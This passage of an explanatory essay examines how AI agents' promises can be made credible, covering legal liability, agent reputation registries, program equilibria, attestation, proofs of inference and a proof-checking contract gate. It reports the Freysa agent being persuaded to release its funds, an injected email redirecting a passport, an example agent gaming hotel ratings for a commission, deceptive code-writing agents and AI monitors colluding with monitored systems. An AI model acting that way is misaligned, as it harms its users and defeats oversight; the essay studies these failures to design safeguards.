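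Moffatt won without any cryptography because Air Canada didn't deny that the chatbot had written those words, and Rivers only had to find that the facts were more likely true than not. Air Canada was a known company with money, and it answered the claim. If it had refused to pay, Moffatt could have filed the order with the provincial court, which would have given it the same force as the court's own orders. If the chatbot had belonged to an anonymous website in an unknown country, Moffatt would not have known whom to sue, even if the statement had been signed.

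The ruling has limited weight as a precedent. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it a milestone but also an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in a message to a mailing list of legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expects many similar cases.

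The order may not have been much of a deterrent either. The refund would have cost Air Canada $650.88, and losing to Moffatt cost it $812.02. At those amounts, ignoring staff time and bad publicity, an airline would save money by refusing all such customers unless at least 80% of them went to the tribunal and won. Most people probably wouldn't spend 15 months on a claim of this size. The bad publicity may well have cost Air Canada more than the order did, and supporters of signed records hope that bad publicity can also deter agents that no tribunal can reach.

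### Letting strangers learn of a breach

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) argues that courts can't hold autonomous agents accountable as they do people, because nobody can shame or imprison an agent, or fine it in any meaningful way. Xu instead proposes giving each agent a cryptographic identity with a public record. Others could add signed reports of misbehavior to the record, and the agent could pledge its reputation as collateral, so that it would lose future business if it defaulted.

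Gossip about a broken promise usually reaches few people, and they can't easily check it. If the agent signed the promise, a stranger can quickly verify what was promised without trusting the person who complains. As in the repeated trust game, a breach harms the agent more when more of its later customers hear about it, so a signed record that reaches them can make the agent keep its word even if nobody can sue it.

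The record has to cover what the agent did as well as what it promised. Suppose Alice publishes the merchant's signed cart with a signed statement that her shoes never arrived. Strangers can verify the merchant's offer, but they can't verify that her statement is true, because she could have signed it even if the shoes had arrived. If 50 of every 1,000 orders fail and all those customers complain, false complaints from only about 5% of the other customers would make any given complaint as likely to be false as true.

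A carrier could sign a record of each delivery, or customers could sign for their parcels. Either would help honest merchants prove they had kept their promises. But customers could refuse to sign unless they got a discount, and a carrier can confirm that a box arrived without knowing what was in it. For a service such as legal research, it may take an expert to judge whether the agent did what it promised.

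A bad record also has to be hard to escape. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), when people were beginning to trade with strangers online under names they could change for free. They found that people who can't tell a newcomer from a returning cheat have to be suspicious of newcomers, so cheating also harms the honest ones.

The trust game illustrates that cost. With a 0.8 chance of another round, a refusal lasting three rounds was enough to deter a breach. If a cheat can return under a new key, investors can impose this penalty only by refusing all newcomers for three rounds. Each refusal costs an honest newcomer $6, for an expected total loss of $14.64 before anyone trusts it. Even this may not work, since an agent could register spare identities in advance and let them age until it needed one.

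Friedman and Resnick considered either charging for new identities or having a trusted issuer give each person only one. With the same numbers, a fee above $12.50 would deter the trustee, since it gains $10 from a breach and needs a new identity only if there is another round. An honest trustee would earn the fee back by the third round in which it is trusted. But like Ethereum's fixed deposit, a fee large enough to protect a $10 transaction does very little to protect one worth $10,000.

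### What agent registries record

ERC-8004, a standard for keeping such records on blockchains, reached Ethereum's main network in January 2026. Its Identity registry lists agents, its Reputation registry holds feedback about them, and its Validation registry holds the results of checks on their work. The Validation registry comes closest to covering actions as well as promises. But *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated with figures to September 1, 2026) measures only the other two, which it identifies as the ones with activity to measure.

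Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains, from at most 321,100 addresses. An address is an account that anyone can create without giving a name. On the Avalanche blockchain, 54 addresses had registered about 1,800 agents. On BNB Chain, which had more than half of all registrations, most addresses had registered just one. They think this fits people opening many accounts in the hope of receiving free tokens, though it could also mean many separate users. A limit on registrations per address would affect the pattern on Avalanche but not the one on BNB Chain.

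The registries also held 505,567 pieces of feedback, but these came from only 21,872 addresses. On BNB Chain, 108 addresses wrote 29,626 entries. On Gnosis, another blockchain, a single address wrote everything in the Reputation registry. A marketplace could be submitting its customers' reviews from one account, so this doesn't prove fraud, but a stranger reading the reviews can't easily tell whether that is the case. Shen and colleagues conclude that the registries "certify that a record exists rather than that it means anything".

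The owner of an ERC-8004 identity can also transfer it, along with the feedback it has collected. A buyer could use a trusted identity to cheat on a large order, then abandon it. The feedback would be genuine, but it would describe how the agent behaved under the previous owner, perhaps with a different model.

An owner could also build up a good record by having two of its own agents trade with each other. It would lose only the network fees, since the payments would move between its own accounts. Real trade between agents may not be much more informative so far. Shen and colleagues examined 432,913 payments made through x402 on one blockchain and found a median of $0.0012. Delivering thousands of services worth a tenth of a cent each doesn't show that an agent would still deliver when it could keep $5,000 instead.

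Shen and colleagues suggest requiring a deposit at registration, or accepting feedback only from people who prove they are real individuals. Either would make false records harder to create. Customers would still need to use the records sensibly. The language models in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments mostly failed to do so, even with accurate records and fixed identities.

### Who can answer for an agent's promise

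Schelling wrote that the right to be sued is the power to make a promise. Today's AI agents can't be sued, so when a court enforces a promise that an agent made, it enforces it against a person or company.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) took this approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024. Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid just because an automated system made it. If the parties haven't agreed on another rule, the system's actions count as those of the person who uses it for that purpose. The model law makes an exception for some unexpected actions. If a shop's agent sells a $1,000 laptop for $1, the buyer may be unable to hold the shop to that price if the buyer ought to have known that the shop could not have expected the sale. The model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

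A customer who wants to rely on such rules has to find out who uses the agent. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose linking agents to legal identities, much as license plates link cars to their drivers. The user's name wouldn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only for legal action, or confirm only that a real person was responsible.

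This would also make bad records harder to escape, because a company that replaced its agent's key would still be the same company. It wouldn't guarantee a remedy, since the company might have no assets, or a court might not accept that the agent's signature was a promise, as in the Ethereum acquittal.

Some scholars would make the agents themselves answerable. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that the law should eventually let sufficiently capable AI systems make contracts, own property and bring claims for harm done to them. Without enforceable agreements, they argue, humans and future systems that pursue their own goals could face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has reason to strike first. In their view, contracts and property would let both sides gain from continued trade and give them something to lose in a conflict.

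By Schelling's reasoning, an AI system with these rights could make more believable promises, because it would own something that a court could take. This is nearly the opposite of Xu's proposal, in which agents do without courts. But the system would have reason to fear a judgment only if it cared about its property, as Salib and Goldstein assume a system with its own goals would.

It is also unclear whom the court would order to pay. If a thousand copies of one model are running and one of them breaks a contract, all the copies might share the debt, or each might be liable only for its own. In the second case, the copy that broke the contract could transfer its money to another copy and shut down. Courts already deal with people who hide assets this way, but a program can do it within seconds and in many countries at once. A court would also need the practical power to seize the property,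 which may be hardest against the highly capable systems Salib and Goldstein have in mind.

Companies might also use their agents' legal status to avoid their own debts. Rivers thought Air Canada was in effect describing its chatbot as a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. If the chatbot had legally been one, Moffatt's order for $812.02 would have been against a chatbot with no money. Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping the company liable alongside its agent. They could also require every agent to own a minimum amount of property, but they would have to decide how much, as with a bond.

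## Agents whose published code is the code that runs

Courts and public records address a breach only after it happens. An agent could instead publish the program that will make its decision, so that others can read in advance what it will do. In the trust game, investing was safe because such a program controlled the money. If the trustee can publish one program and run another, the published program is no more binding than a promise.

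### Two programs that compare their texts

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. A computer runs the programs, and each can read the other's text before it decides. For the prisoner's dilemma, he had both players submit the same program, which in plain English reads:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

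With the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. Suppose Bob submits Tennenholtz's program. Alice's result depends on what she submits:

| Alice's program | Her move | Bob's move | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same text as Bob's | cooperate | cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| "always cooperate" | cooperate | defect | 0 | 3 |
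| "always defect" | defect | defect | 1 | 1 |

If she changes her text at all, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1, so she does best to submit the copy. The same reasoning applies to Bob. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing only their own program. The players cooperate in a game they play only once, with no deposit.

Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so Alice and Bob still have to agree on which text to submit. A bare promise can help them agree. If Alice says "I'll submit this file" and then submits "always defect", she gets 1 whether or not Bob believed her, so she gains nothing by lying. Aumann's objection to promises in the stag hunt is much weaker here because Bob's program checks the text before it cooperates.

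All of this assumes the submitted programs decide what the players do. Suppose Alice sends Bob a copy of his own program, but the computer acting for her runs "always defect". Bob's program cooperates because the two texts match, so she gets 3 and he gets 0. The same could happen if she had hashed and signed the text, since the hash and signature would both be valid.

Tennenholtz rules this out by having a shared computer run both programs. He also assumes that someone carries out the moves the programs select, and notes that the computer itself doesn't need the authority to do so. In his example, two programmers, one of them Alice, decide whether to open their private disk space to the public. If Alice's program selects "allow" but she can keep her disk closed, she is in the same position as the trustee with $20 in its account.

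In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) prove a more general result for two-player games. Each player can choose a commitment device, such as a program or a lawyer with fixed instructions, that responds to the other player's device. Either player can also decline to commit. With suitable devices, the players can reach in equilibrium any average payoffs the game allows, as long as each gets at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1, so mutual cooperation qualifies.

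Conditional commitments can contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. They solve this by making each commitment device respond to the other device itself, not to the action it produces. They describe their devices as "mathematical constructs" and leave open which ones could exist in practice.

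### Recognizing a program that isn't a copy

Comparing texts is a strict test. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs would defect against each other if one were in C++ and the other in Python. An extra space would have the same effect. If two companies wrote their agents separately, the agents would almost never cooperate this way.

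Alternatively, an agent can look for a proof of what the other program will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

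Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if their searches are long enough, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first. Let *X* be the statement "both copies cooperate". If a short enough proof of *X* exists, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes *X* true. So the proof system can establish that if *X* is provable, *X* is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. The 2016 paper developed a version of the theorem for searches of limited length. If DupocBot's proof system proves only true statements, it finds no proof that a program that always defects will cooperate, so nobody can exploit it.

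A program can also simulate its opponent, but two programs that simulate each other could run forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a way to prevent this. With a small probability, say 5%, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, and both cooperate. A program that always defects against one of them gets a payoff of 3 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, or 1.1 on average, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. With three players, a simulation that doesn't cooperate immediately has to simulate two others. Each simulation therefore starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the simplest version of this method may never finish.

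These methods have been hard to use outside theory. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament that gave programs each other's code, the top three programs ignored that code and played randomly.

### Language models as readers and authors

A language model can often tell what a program does without proving it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked the models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly 88.0% of the time when the researchers removed comments and hid the names of the strategies,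 and 84.2% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

Whether that is good enough depends on the payoffs. Suppose Bob's program cooperates only if a language model judges Alice's program to be cooperative, and the model is right with probability *r* whether or not her program is cooperative. A cooperative program earns Alice 2*r* on average. A defecting program earns her 3 if the model misjudges it and 1 if it doesn't, which averages 3 − 2*r*. She does better to cooperate if *r* is above 0.75. At 0.88, cooperating earns 1.76 on average and defecting earns 1.24.

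But nobody wrote the programs in the benchmark to fool the reader. Alice could privately test many disguised versions of a defecting program and submit the one the model misjudges most often. If the model misjudged that version half the time, she would average 2 by defecting. Newer models may read code more accurately, but they can also disguise it better.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other and revise them after seeing the opponent's previous code. They told some agents to maximize their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the deceptive agents regularly wrote code meant to mislead, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. When the researchers simulated selection among the three types in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and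 so was a population of deceptive ones. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first round, and later versions relied more on the history of play.

Glass replaced the programs with short documents in ordinary English. One player decides whether to share a sum equally or take all of it, after seeing the other player's document. The documents that did well called for sharing with cooperators and taking from exploiters. Mirror, the best of the nine, called for sharing with anyone whose document would do the same in return. But no player could depart from its document, because a separate model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both documents and made every decision. The result therefore shows which published strategies do well when applied faithfully, but not whether an agent would follow its own.

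Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge a similar limitation, since their agents always saw the opponent's real code. Companies may not want to reveal their agents' code. If the agent of Schelling's house buyer published its instructions, the seller might learn that the buyer would pay $20,000. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) describe a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm its strength, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. They propose programs that reveal private information only to a program that will reciprocate and won't misuse it. They described such abilities then as "inaccessible to current systems".

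Openness between agents isn't always good for everyone else. In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, programs that knew more about each other could sustain more cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers see this partly as a warning, because developers sometimes use one AI system to check another, and the two could use the same knowledge to collude.

### What a hash of a language model leaves open

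Suppose a travel company's agent runs on a language model with the instruction "refund every canceled trip". The company publishes a hash of the instruction and a hash of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Customers can later confirm that nobody has changed the instruction or the weights.

The agent's behavior also depends on the data it receives and the tools it uses. If the company's booking system wrongly reports that a trip went ahead, the same model with the same instruction will refuse the refund. The model may also write "refund approved" and call a payment program that the company has switched off, so the customer isn't paid. Neither hash covers the booking system or the payment program.

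Most language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same request. If a model grants valid refunds 97% of the time, it will wrongly refuse about 30 customers in every thousand. A dishonest company could rerun the model after each approval until it refused. With up to 100 attempts, the company would get a refusal about 95% of the time, and every answer would still come from the published model. The company and the customer could prevent this by each sealing a number with a hash beforehand, as in the rock-paper-scissors example, and using the two numbers together to fix the model's random choices.

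The hashes also don't show that the company uses this model to handle refunds. The company could publish the weights of a generous model and run a stingier one, as Alice did when she sent Bob one program and ran another. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, note that much research on cooperation between AI systems assumes that agents can commit to running particular code. An intermediary could inspect the company's computers and vouch for the model. But the company could bribe the intermediary to lie, and Sun and colleagues think the intermediary could accept at little risk, because no single agent would have evidence of the cheating.

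### Freysa's published rule

Freysa, an AI agent launched in November 2024 as a contest, controlled a pot of cryptocurrency and had a published instruction never to release it. Anyone could pay to send the agent a message, most of each fee went into the pot, and a player who talked the agent into releasing the money would win it. The first 481 messages failed, but the 482nd got the agent to release about $47,000 to its sender.

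The surrounding software let the language model approve a transfer, and the rule was only part of the model's input. The payment therefore didn't require anyone to swap the model or edit the rule, and a hash of the instruction would have matched before and after. Players could read the published rule to learn what the agent was supposed to do, but the model could still violate it.

An instruction that usually works can also fail when people keep trying. If each message had a 0.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 482 messages would succeed would be about 62%. A language model that makes a promise may have to resist every customer who would gain by persuading it to break that promise, and some of them can write thousands of messages.

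If ordinary code had blocked every transfer, no message to the model could have released the money. The digital wallet in AP2 uses this approach when it refuses any payment above the buyer's limit, even if someone has persuaded the shopping agent to make it.

### Three ways to tie a program to what happens

A smart contract is published code that directly controls money. Thousands of computers on a blockchain run the same code and compare the results, so the contract's author can't quietly run a different version. Anyone relying on the contract still has to check that the code has no mistakes and that nobody has kept the power to replace it. If the contract depends on events outside the blockchain, someone also has to report them.

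A large language model is far too big to run this way, because every computer on the network would have to repeat its calculations. A contract can hold an agent's money and take instructions from a model running elsewhere. The contract then enforces only the limits in its own code, so if it pays whenever the model approves, it is no more reliable than the model.

**Attestation** uses a processor that can run a program in a protected area, which is meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing what is inside. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs a statement containing that hash, using a key that traces back to the chip's maker. The program can create its own signing key inside the protected area and have the processor include the public half in the statement. If the protection holds, anyone who receives a message signed with that key can conclude that it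 came from this program.

Customers then have to trust the chip's maker and whoever has physical access to the machine. They also need someone to have read the program and confirmed that it produces the hash in the statement. If the program sends its questions to a language model on another company's servers, the statement covers the program but not the model.

The owner can also switch the machine off. This doesn't break a promise never to publish a secret, but it does break a promise to pay someone tomorrow. Suppose the key to the trustee's $20 exists only inside the protected area. The trustee gets $10 if it lets the program run and nothing if it switches the machine off for good, so it has a reason to leave the machine on. It loses that reason if it can get at the money another way.

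**A proof of inference** is a short mathematical proof that a model with particular weights produced a particular output from a particular input. The company can keep the weights secret and publish only their hash. Customers have to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but not the company's hardware. For the travel company, a proof would show that the published model had refused the refund, but not that the booking record was accurate. If the proof didn't fix the model's random choices, the company could also have discarded earlier approvals and rerun the model until it refused.

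Such proofs take a lot of computing. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that the proofs made running a model about 10 to 20 times slower, for models the size of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. They also describe a method that takes less computing, which is to accept results by default, let others check them, and penalize anyone caught cheating. They warn that this fails when a single breach can pay far more than the penalty, and cite a $20 million loss that appears to be the Ethereum theft of April 2023.

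| Method | What it ties together | What others still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a model's weights | a short string and a file | that the company uses the file at all |
| Smart contract | published code and the money it holds | the blockchain, the code, and any reports from outside |
| Attestation | a running program and its signing key | the chip's maker and whoever can reach the machine |
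| Proof of inference | a model, an input and an output | the input, and whoever acts on the output |

A proof of inference doesn't make anyone act on the output. If the published model approves a refund and the company doesn't pay, the customer can prove that the model approved it but still doesn't have the money. To bind itself to pay, the company would have to connect the output to a system that pays automatically, such as a smart contract that releases the money after checking the proof.

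### An agent that held its own passwords

In October 2024, Flashbots and the AI company Nous Research released an agent called tee_hee_he, with its own X account and Ethereum wallet. The owners of many supposedly independent agents on social media could log in and write the posts themselves. To prevent this, Flashbots and Nous ran tee_hee_he in protected hardware meant to keep its passwords and keys from everyone, including themselves, for a limited time. Attestation let outsiders check which program held the passwords and keys.

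This is a strategic commitment in Schelling's sense, since the makers visibly gave up an option. But it covered only who controlled the accounts, not what the agent would post or how it would spend its money, and running a language model inside protected hardware doesn't make it harder to persuade. Freysa had a strict rule about what would happen to its money but left the decision to a model that strangers could persuade. An agent that has to keep a promise to pay needs protection against both its owner and the people who talk to it.

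The arrangement also depended on companies that the hardware did not constrain. X could suspend the account or give someone else access to it, no matter which program held the password. No company controlled the Ethereum wallet, so whoever held its key had full control of it.

### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, several research teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protection on widely used Intel and AMD processors. One of the attacks, published in October by a team that included researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, needed equipment costing less than $1,000. The team extracted attestation keys from a machine with all current security updates.

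An attacker with such a key can sign a statement that a certain program is running in protected hardware while running something else on an ordinary computer. Alice could again show Bob one program and use another, this time with the chip maker's apparent confirmation that she was running the one she showed him. The chip maker can cancel a stolen key, but only after finding out about the theft.

Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and that operators should control who can reach their machines. That is reasonable for a hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company and mainly worries about hackers or a curious administrator. It is less reassuring when the promiser owns the machine. A trustee that stands to gain $10 won't spend $1,000 on an attack, but one looking after $20 million might, and it could use a single stolen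 key to support many false statements.

Keeping the machine in a guarded data center run by another company would help. The investor would then rely on that company's guards and reputation as well as the chip, and would need evidence that the machine was there. An ordinary attestation does not provide that evidence, because it identifies the processor and the program but not the building.

### Other ways an AI system might commit itself

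The methods so far depend on hardware, blockchains and companies that exist today. Leskelä considers what much more capable AI systems might do if no outside authority could enforce agreements between them. Most directly, each system could read the other's design. Researchers once expected advanced AI to have a compact design that made this possible, but current systems come from large-scale training and are very hard to interpret. Future systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read if that got them better deals. Even so, a system could set something up elsewhere before the inspection, such as a second program that takes back whatever the first one hands over.

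Systems that couldn't read each other might jointly build a far more capable one to examine their intentions. It would report whether each system was likely to keep an agreement, without having to punish anyone. Leskelä suspects this would take a lot of resources. Scientists know how the 302 neurons of a tiny worm connect but still can't explain most of what the worm does, so the examiner might need to be vastly more capable than the systems it examined. The gains from more reliable agreements would have to justify those resources.

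A network of partial trust might require fewer resources. Suppose system A can trust B because they share many components, and B can trust C because they have a long history together. A and C can then deal through B, although neither can judge the other directly. Trust would weaken as the chain grew longer. If each link is 90% reliable and a single failure ruins the deal, a chain of two links is 81% reliable and a chain of nine is about 39% reliable, just below the 40% that the investor in the trust game needs.

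A system could also hand one negotiation to a simpler agent, trained for it while the other side watched. The other side might understand this agent much better than they understand the system that owns it. But Leskelä thinks carrying out what the agent agrees to would probably require a more capable system, which the other side couldn't read.

Most of these routes need the other side's cooperation, so Leskelä thinks they suit promises better than threats. A trading partner has a reason to inspect an agent that offers a good deal. The target of an extortion attempt can refuse to inspect the agent, which makes the threat much less effective. Simple automatic devices are the exception, because a target can understand them easily.

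## A gate that checks each action against a contract

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose checking each action an agent takes under an agreement, much as AP2's digital wallet checks each payment. They start from the premise that an agent's instructions, policies and deals are text, "and text cannot make it comply". The agent may make a mistake, follow orders planted in an email, or work for a company whose interests differ from the customer's. They therefore put a program between the agent and its tools. The program carries out an action only if the agent supplies a mathematical proof that the action complies with the agreement.

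This strategic commitment would bind even the GPT-4 agents that signed contracts, broke them and paid the penalty, because it makes a breach impossible.

### The travel contract

In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book hotels for three nights and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, so the two sides first sign a contract in a formal language that a computer can check. Three clauses must hold at every moment. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees. It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and it may send the passport only to the consulate.

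The contract also has a goal, which is a confirmed booking for each night and a granted visa. The family places 300 euros in escrow as the agency's fee, separate from the travel budget. Once the agent proves it has reached the goal, the agency gets the fee and the family can't veto the payment. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

The agent runs inside an isolated program called the Airlock, which holds the escrow and the passport. The agent can reach the outside world only through five tools, which rate a hotel, book a room, download mail, send the passport and claim the fee. Anyone can host the Airlock, because both sides use attestation to check which software is running. No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the parties choose a language model and a prompt when they sign and agree to accept the model's ratings.

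In the paper's sample session, the agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros because the hotel pays the agency a commission. To do so, it has to prove that every hotel it has booked will have a rating of at least 7. The Belvedere has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses the booking. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again to try to get a higher one, but the Airlock has stored the first rating and returns 5 again.

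The Hotel Aurora gets an 8, and the agent asks to book it for the first night at 900 euros. The agent has spent nothing so far, so the proof has to show little more than that 900 ≤ 2,000 and 8 ≥ 7. The Airlock accepts the proof and makes the booking.

Later, someone posing as the visa office emails the agent and tells it to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. The Airlock blocks the agent's attempt because the address isn't the consulate's, so it doesn't need to detect the trick. The agent can't leak the passport's contents another way, because it never sees them. The Airlock also refuses when the agent claims its fee while the visa is still pending. Once the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent proves that it has met the goal and the Airlock pays the agency 300 euros.

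### What the agent has to prove

Let *C(s)* mean that the clauses hold in situation *s*. Before a call runs, the agent has to prove that

*C(s′)* holds for every *s′* the call could lead to, starting from any *s* that satisfies *C* and fits what the agent can see

A written model of each tool defines the possible outcomes of a call, including failures and outside changes during the call. If the agent can see only that it has committed between 900 and 1,000 euros, it can't prove that a booking for 1,050 is safe, even if the true figure is 900. The model must also allow at least one outcome for every call, because otherwise a call it doesn't cover would pass with no outcome *s′* to check.

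The Airlock writes the statement to be proved and the agent supplies only the proof, because an agent that wrote both might prove something easier. Ciliberto and colleagues cite agents that exploited a proof-submission system by changing the notation, which can make a hard-to-prove statement trivially true.

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The agent finds the proof and the gate checks it, so nobody has to trust the agent. The idea comes from George Necula's 1997 proposal for proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run.

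A simpler gate could apply a fixed rule, such as a limit of 600 euros a night. That would keep a three-night trip within 2,000 euros, but it would reject one night at 900 followed by two at 500, even though the total is only 1,900. An agent that instead proves each step keeps the trip within budget can divide the money among the nights in any way that fits the total.

### What the theorems promise and assume

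The first main theorem is that, whatever the agent requests, the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, even while a call is running. The second is that a contract can end in only three ways: it never starts because the starting conditions weren't met, the agency gets its fee after reaching the goal, or the Airlock terminates the contract for an agreed reason. Further theorems extend these guarantees from the Airlock's records to the outside world, and to every possible agent, including a malicious one.

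None of the assumptions concerns the agent's intentions, but they ask a good deal of everything else:

| What has to be true | How it could fail the family |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets the agent "prove" that 2,300 is less than 2,000 |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has a copy of the card details and pays a hotel directly |
| The models cover everything the tools can do | A retry after a lost connection books two rooms, but the model allows for only one |
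| The records fit the world | The records show a room that the hotel has since given away |
| The clauses protect what the family cares about | The rooms are in the wrong city |
| The Airlock runs as specified | Its host switches the machine off before the refund |

In the paper's design, the Airlock records the amount of each payment before it instructs the payment company, and keeps the entry even if it gets no reply. Late charges then can't exceed the budget, even after the contract has closed. If the Airlock recorded payments only when receipts arrived, the agent could pay 1,200 euros for one stay and, while the first receipt was delayed, another 1,200 for a second. Each payment would look safe, but the family would owe 2,400.

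This works only if the payment company never charges more than each instruction allows. The Airlock can't prove this, or that a hotel will honor a confirmation, although it can check who sent the confirmation. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record who is responsible for each assumption before they sign. But if the payment company overcharges, the family still has to get its money back from the company.

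### Promises to refrain and promises to act

The clauses about the budget, the hotels and the passport are promises not to do something. The agent can break them only by making a call, and the Airlock can refuse that call. But the agency also promised to arrange a trip. An agent that does nothing for 30 days keeps all of those clauses but doesn't arrange the trip, and there is no call for the Airlock to refuse.

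Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. A gate that checks one step at a time can enforce only safety properties.

The agency's reason to arrange the trip is the 300-euro fee. It does better to finish if the remaining work would cost it 200 euros, but not if a more profitable customer turns up and finishing would cost it 350 euros in lost business. If it stops, the family recovers the 300 euros, perhaps a month later, but may already owe money for rooms it can't use. The contract could require the agency to put down a deposit to cover such losses, which would have to be large enough, as in the trust game.

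The family's promise to pay the agency is also a promise to act. The Airlock can secure that promise much better because it already holds the money and can make the payment itself. The same is true of any promise to hand over something the enforcer already holds, but a week of the agency's future work can't be held in escrow.

The Airlock can also act on its own between the agent's calls, for example to close a contract before its deadline. It may need to keep money in reserve for this. Suppose an agent runs cloud computing jobs on a budget of 100 euros. If the jobs cost 2 euros a minute and take up to five minutes to shut down, the Airlock has to begin the shutdown by the time the bill reaches 90 euros. For contracts with a deadline, the theorem guarantees that the payment or refund procedure starts in time, but the bank might still fail to complete the transfer.

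### When the contract leaves something out

The Airlock enforces a badly written contract as strictly as a good one. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates or destinations to match. An agent could satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip.

The paper's own travel contract has similar gaps. As summarized there, it requires a booking for each night but doesn't say where, so the agent could book three hotels in three countries. If the Belvedere had been rated 7, the agent could have spent the whole 2,000 euros there and collected the commission. The family's agent has a conflict of interest, which the contract limits only where someone thought to write a clause.

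Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, observe that contracts between people are usually incomplete, and perhaps necessarily so, because they don't specify what to do in every situation. People fill the gaps using a structure outside the contract. A human travel agent knows without being told that the three nights should be in the same place, and expects a customer or a judge to think so too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI that can fill gaps in the same way. The Airlock doesn't attempt this. It can stop a hostile agent from crossing a written limit, but such an agent has every reason to look for limits that were left out of the contract.

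One possible remedy is to have another AI system draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language, and search for absurd trips that would satisfy them, so the family can fix the contract before signing. A language model can judge requirements that are hard to formalize, as it does when rating hotels, but a hotel could write its description to inflate its rating. A misleading rating of 7 would still satisfy the clause.

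Ciliberto and colleagues have published the system's code, along with versions of their definitions and proofs that a computer has checked using Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. This makes an error in the reasoning unlikely, but it doesn't test whether a real payment company or hotel meets the assumptions.

The paper reports no trials on practical tasks, and the session with the two hotels is an illustration with simplified proofs. So the paper gives no evidence of how often agents would find the proofs they need, or how much work it would take to write the contracts. An agent that can't find a proof in time can't act, even if the action is harmless. The researchers say that any future evaluation should count completed tasks as well as breaches, since a gate that refused everything would never allow a breach. So far, their theory covers one agent working under one contract.

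### Preventing a breach or punishing it

Researchers who design rules for software agents have long discussed whether to make breaches impossible. Jones and Sergot (1993), in *On the Characterisation of Law and Computer Systems*, proposed analyzing computer systems in the same terms as legal ones. In this field, *regimentation* means making a violation impossible, as the Airlock does. *Enforcement* has the narrower meaning of detecting a violation and responding to it, as Ethereum's slashing does.

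Some systems, such as the one in *Agent Contracts* (2026), are harder to classify. It automatically terminates an agent for violating a limit such as a budget, which the paper calls "regimented enforcement". Suppose an agent has spent $95 of its $100 budget and makes a call that turns out to cost $20. Terminating it afterwards prevents further spending, but it has already spent $115. The Airlock would have required proof beforehand that the call couldn't cost more than $5.

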